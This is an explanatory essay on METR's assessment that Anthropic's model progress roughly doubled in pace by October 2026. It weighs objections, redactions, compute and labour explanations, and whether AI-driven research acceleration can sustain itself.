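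By October, staff answering informal polls on Slack estimated an average gain of about 12 times from their most capable internal model. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. One researcher said that some experiments weren't worth the trouble when coding an idea took a day or two, and that staff now test many more ideas. Those experiments still have to wait for chips, so a researcher can feel much faster without the company's models improving at nearly the same rate.

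### How METR measured the pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure that rate directly. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

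The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score in the same way as the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built. METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This let the team include models that Anthropic never released, which outsiders would have missed. It then compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

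| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The interval in the top row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the estimate also depends on how METR assumes difficulty is distributed across tasks, and most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The overall judgement also draws on other evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade.

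METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its scores are the better guide. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which exaggerates any later acceleration.

On the other hand, the baseline includes the arrival of reasoning models, and Epoch AI had already found that progress sped up around that time. Its result held under four ways of preparing the data, including one that keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. If METR is right, Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled compared with a period that was already fast for the industry.

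### Objections from the spring

Sceptics had already questioned an earlier sign of acceleration, Mythos Preview's unusually high score. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises two doubts, one of which is that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would make its own index give higher scores than Epoch AI's independent tests. The technology writer Ramez Naam tried to adjust for such differences by using a Claude model to put Mythos Preview's score on a comparable scale.

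The other doubt is that the jump could have come from one unusually large training run. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models larger than Anthropic's previous best. If the jump did come from such a run, progress might slow again once compute returned to its trend.

METR's data are stronger evidence against the doubt about compute than against the doubt about benchmarks. The team saw Anthropic's figures for training compute and was confident that faster compute growth does not explain the acceleration. The newest internal models also make a one-off jump less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 times to 1.9. But the index is Anthropic's own, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, so an objection like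 Naam's could still hold.

Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The assessors are therefore less likely to have read their own expectations into ambiguous data.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the company's scaling policy, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

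The redactions cover the points that matter most for forecasting. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that they include METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Mowshowitz says Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly METR searched or what it ruled out.

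Public statements can also lag behind what a company knows. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

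### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

Cotra worked out how much AI would have to help researchers in order to double progress. The calculation has three steps:

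1. Capability depends on effective compute, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
2. Finding more efficient methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the acceleration, or 4 to 9 times.
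3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary gain in labour is perhaps 10 times.

The result in step 1 follows if efficiency gains used to supply between half and two thirds of progress. If they supplied half, for example, they would have to triple for total progress to double, with the other sources unchanged.

Cotra points out that a tenfold gain in labour is close to the 12 times that staff reported. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the poll was very informal, and the calculation could easily have produced a much lower or higher number and assumes that experiment compute did not grow faster than before.

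Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that last assumption. When AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. The essay uses a formula by Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute both triple, progress becomes three times as fast, but tripling labour alone would make it only 1.8 times as fast (3^0.55). Tadepalli concludes that once the added research compute is counted, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

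METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because it does not cover experiment compute. The labour required in Cotra's calculation also depends heavily on research compute. If research compute rose to three times its old trend, making efficiency grow 2.5 times as fast would take only about twice the labour (2.5²/3), not six times.

Tadepalli's argument is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, but the company could also have afforded to do it. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue, which pays for compute, had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI.

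AI is in one sense also responsible for the extra compute, since having more ideas made the compute worth buying. But a forecast that assumes a fixed stock of chips has to exclude the acceleration that came from the extra compute, because the company could not have bought more chips.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In September, before METR published its assessment, Cunningham and colleagues used public data to estimate how strong the loop would have to be. Progress sustains itself when:

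r × (rise in research effort per point of capability) × 6.5 > 1

A point is one unit of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 comes from comparing models' scores with their training compute. A 1% rise in effective compute adds about 0.065 points, so algorithms must become roughly 15% (1/6.5) more efficient to raise a score by one point.

They set r, the returns to software research, at 1 because training efficiency, staff and the supply of chips had each risen about threefold a year. With r at 1, research effort has to rise by 15% after a 15% gain in efficiency to keep up the pace, because new ideas become harder to find. If the extra point of capability adds at least that much research effort, progress can keep accelerating without new staff or chips. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer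 model raised its research productivity by 15%.

The estimate of what a point has actually been worth starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that time, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the average gain per point is:

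4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9%

That is below the 15% threshold, and it is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also note that research as a whole speeds up less than the tasks people do, because labour is only one input to research. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, making labour four times as productive would raise research effort only 2.1-fold, or 5% per point.

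The threshold is no firmer than the estimate, because it depends on r:

| Past yearly growth | r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency 3 times, research input 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| Efficiency 10 times, research input 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| Efficiency 3 times, research input 5 times | 0.7 | 23% |

Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, even the 9% estimate would be above the threshold. But research input may also have grown faster than threefold recently, as companies moved compute to internal coding models, and this would make the threshold harder to reach. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because they did not know how much companies spend on that compute, and because their efficiency figure came from an earlier period.

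An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to be rising. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### Does METR's finding change the calculation?

METR's finding makes a rising return more likely but does not show that the return has passed 15%. If Cotra is right that AI has made labour ten times as productive, and if labour and experiment compute matter equally, research effort has risen 3.2-fold (√10), or about 7% per point over 16 points. Anthropic's best models are now more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the true average would be lower.

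The recent return could be much higher than the average, but over the year since October 2025 it probably averaged less than 15% per point, even if AI had contributed nothing before then. A 15% return would require the whole 3.2-fold rise to have come within the last seven or eight points. The 16 points separate models released no more than 19 months apart, so scores were rising by at least ten points a year, and the year since October 2025 probably covered more than eight points.

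These numbers don't rule out higher returns in the last few months of the year. METR thought AI became the main cause of the acceleration only after late 2025, so the gains may have been concentrated in the later months. On the other hand, if Tadepalli is right about research compute, AI raised research effort by less than this example assumes.

Doubled progress is also not a direct test of the condition, which concerns what would happen if staff and chips stopped growing, because Anthropic kept adding both. Even if the loop is well below the threshold, better coding tools can double the pace of progress for a time by letting a growing staff try more ideas, and then add little further speedup.

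For this reason, extrapolations from METR's result need care. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz makes a similar argument. The 15% threshold is meant to determine whether it compounds. Cunningham and colleagues call for repeated measurements of the return per point, ideally by giving randomly chosen researchers a more capable model and measuring how much more they achieve.

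### Has AI found better ways to learn?

The clearest documented cases of AI improving training are engineering optimizations. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had made one of the kernels used to train its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. The faster kernel did not change how the network learned or the data it learned from.

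Anthropic has reported a much larger gain on an internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 reached about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. The trend is directly relevant to the loop because successive models are getting better at a task that helps produce their successors.

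But a 52-fold gain on the test does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. If leading training runs already use about 20% of their chips' peak speed, as Together AI estimates, keeping the chips busier can speed them up fivefold at most. The code in the test must have started out far below 20% of peak speed, unless the models also reduced the number of operations that training needed. Such a reduction would count as algorithmic efficiency, but the 52-fold figure does not separate it from faster code.

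Finding a better learning method also requires judgement about what to try. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparisons of AI research decisions made by human researchers and by Claude. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This is some evidence that newer models choose research directions better. However, making a good decision at one point in a project achieves less than finding a new method, and many useful research decisions concern data or settings rather than the learning method.

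Studies of whole research projects have had mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report one in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. They also report a study in which AI attempted research on its own, which found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out. Neither study tested whether a resulting method could make a large model learn from less compute or fewer examples.

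METR's main measure does not answer the question either, because a benchmark index can rise with better training data, more practice tasks or more compute for each answer, as well as with a better architecture. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which makes it likely that software progress in the broad sense has accelerated. The team had access to Anthropic's data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, which might show where the gains came from, but little of that data is public. Staff did describe early signs of AI working more autonomously in some parts of model training.

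Anthropic could measure how much of the gain comes from better learning by repeating Patel and Han's comparison of old and new methods on old and new data. It would train models from random parameters with its methods from October 2025 and October 2026, using the same data and compute, at more than one scale. If the newer methods did much better, and records showed that AI had proposed the important changes, that would be direct evidence that AI had improved how its successors learn.
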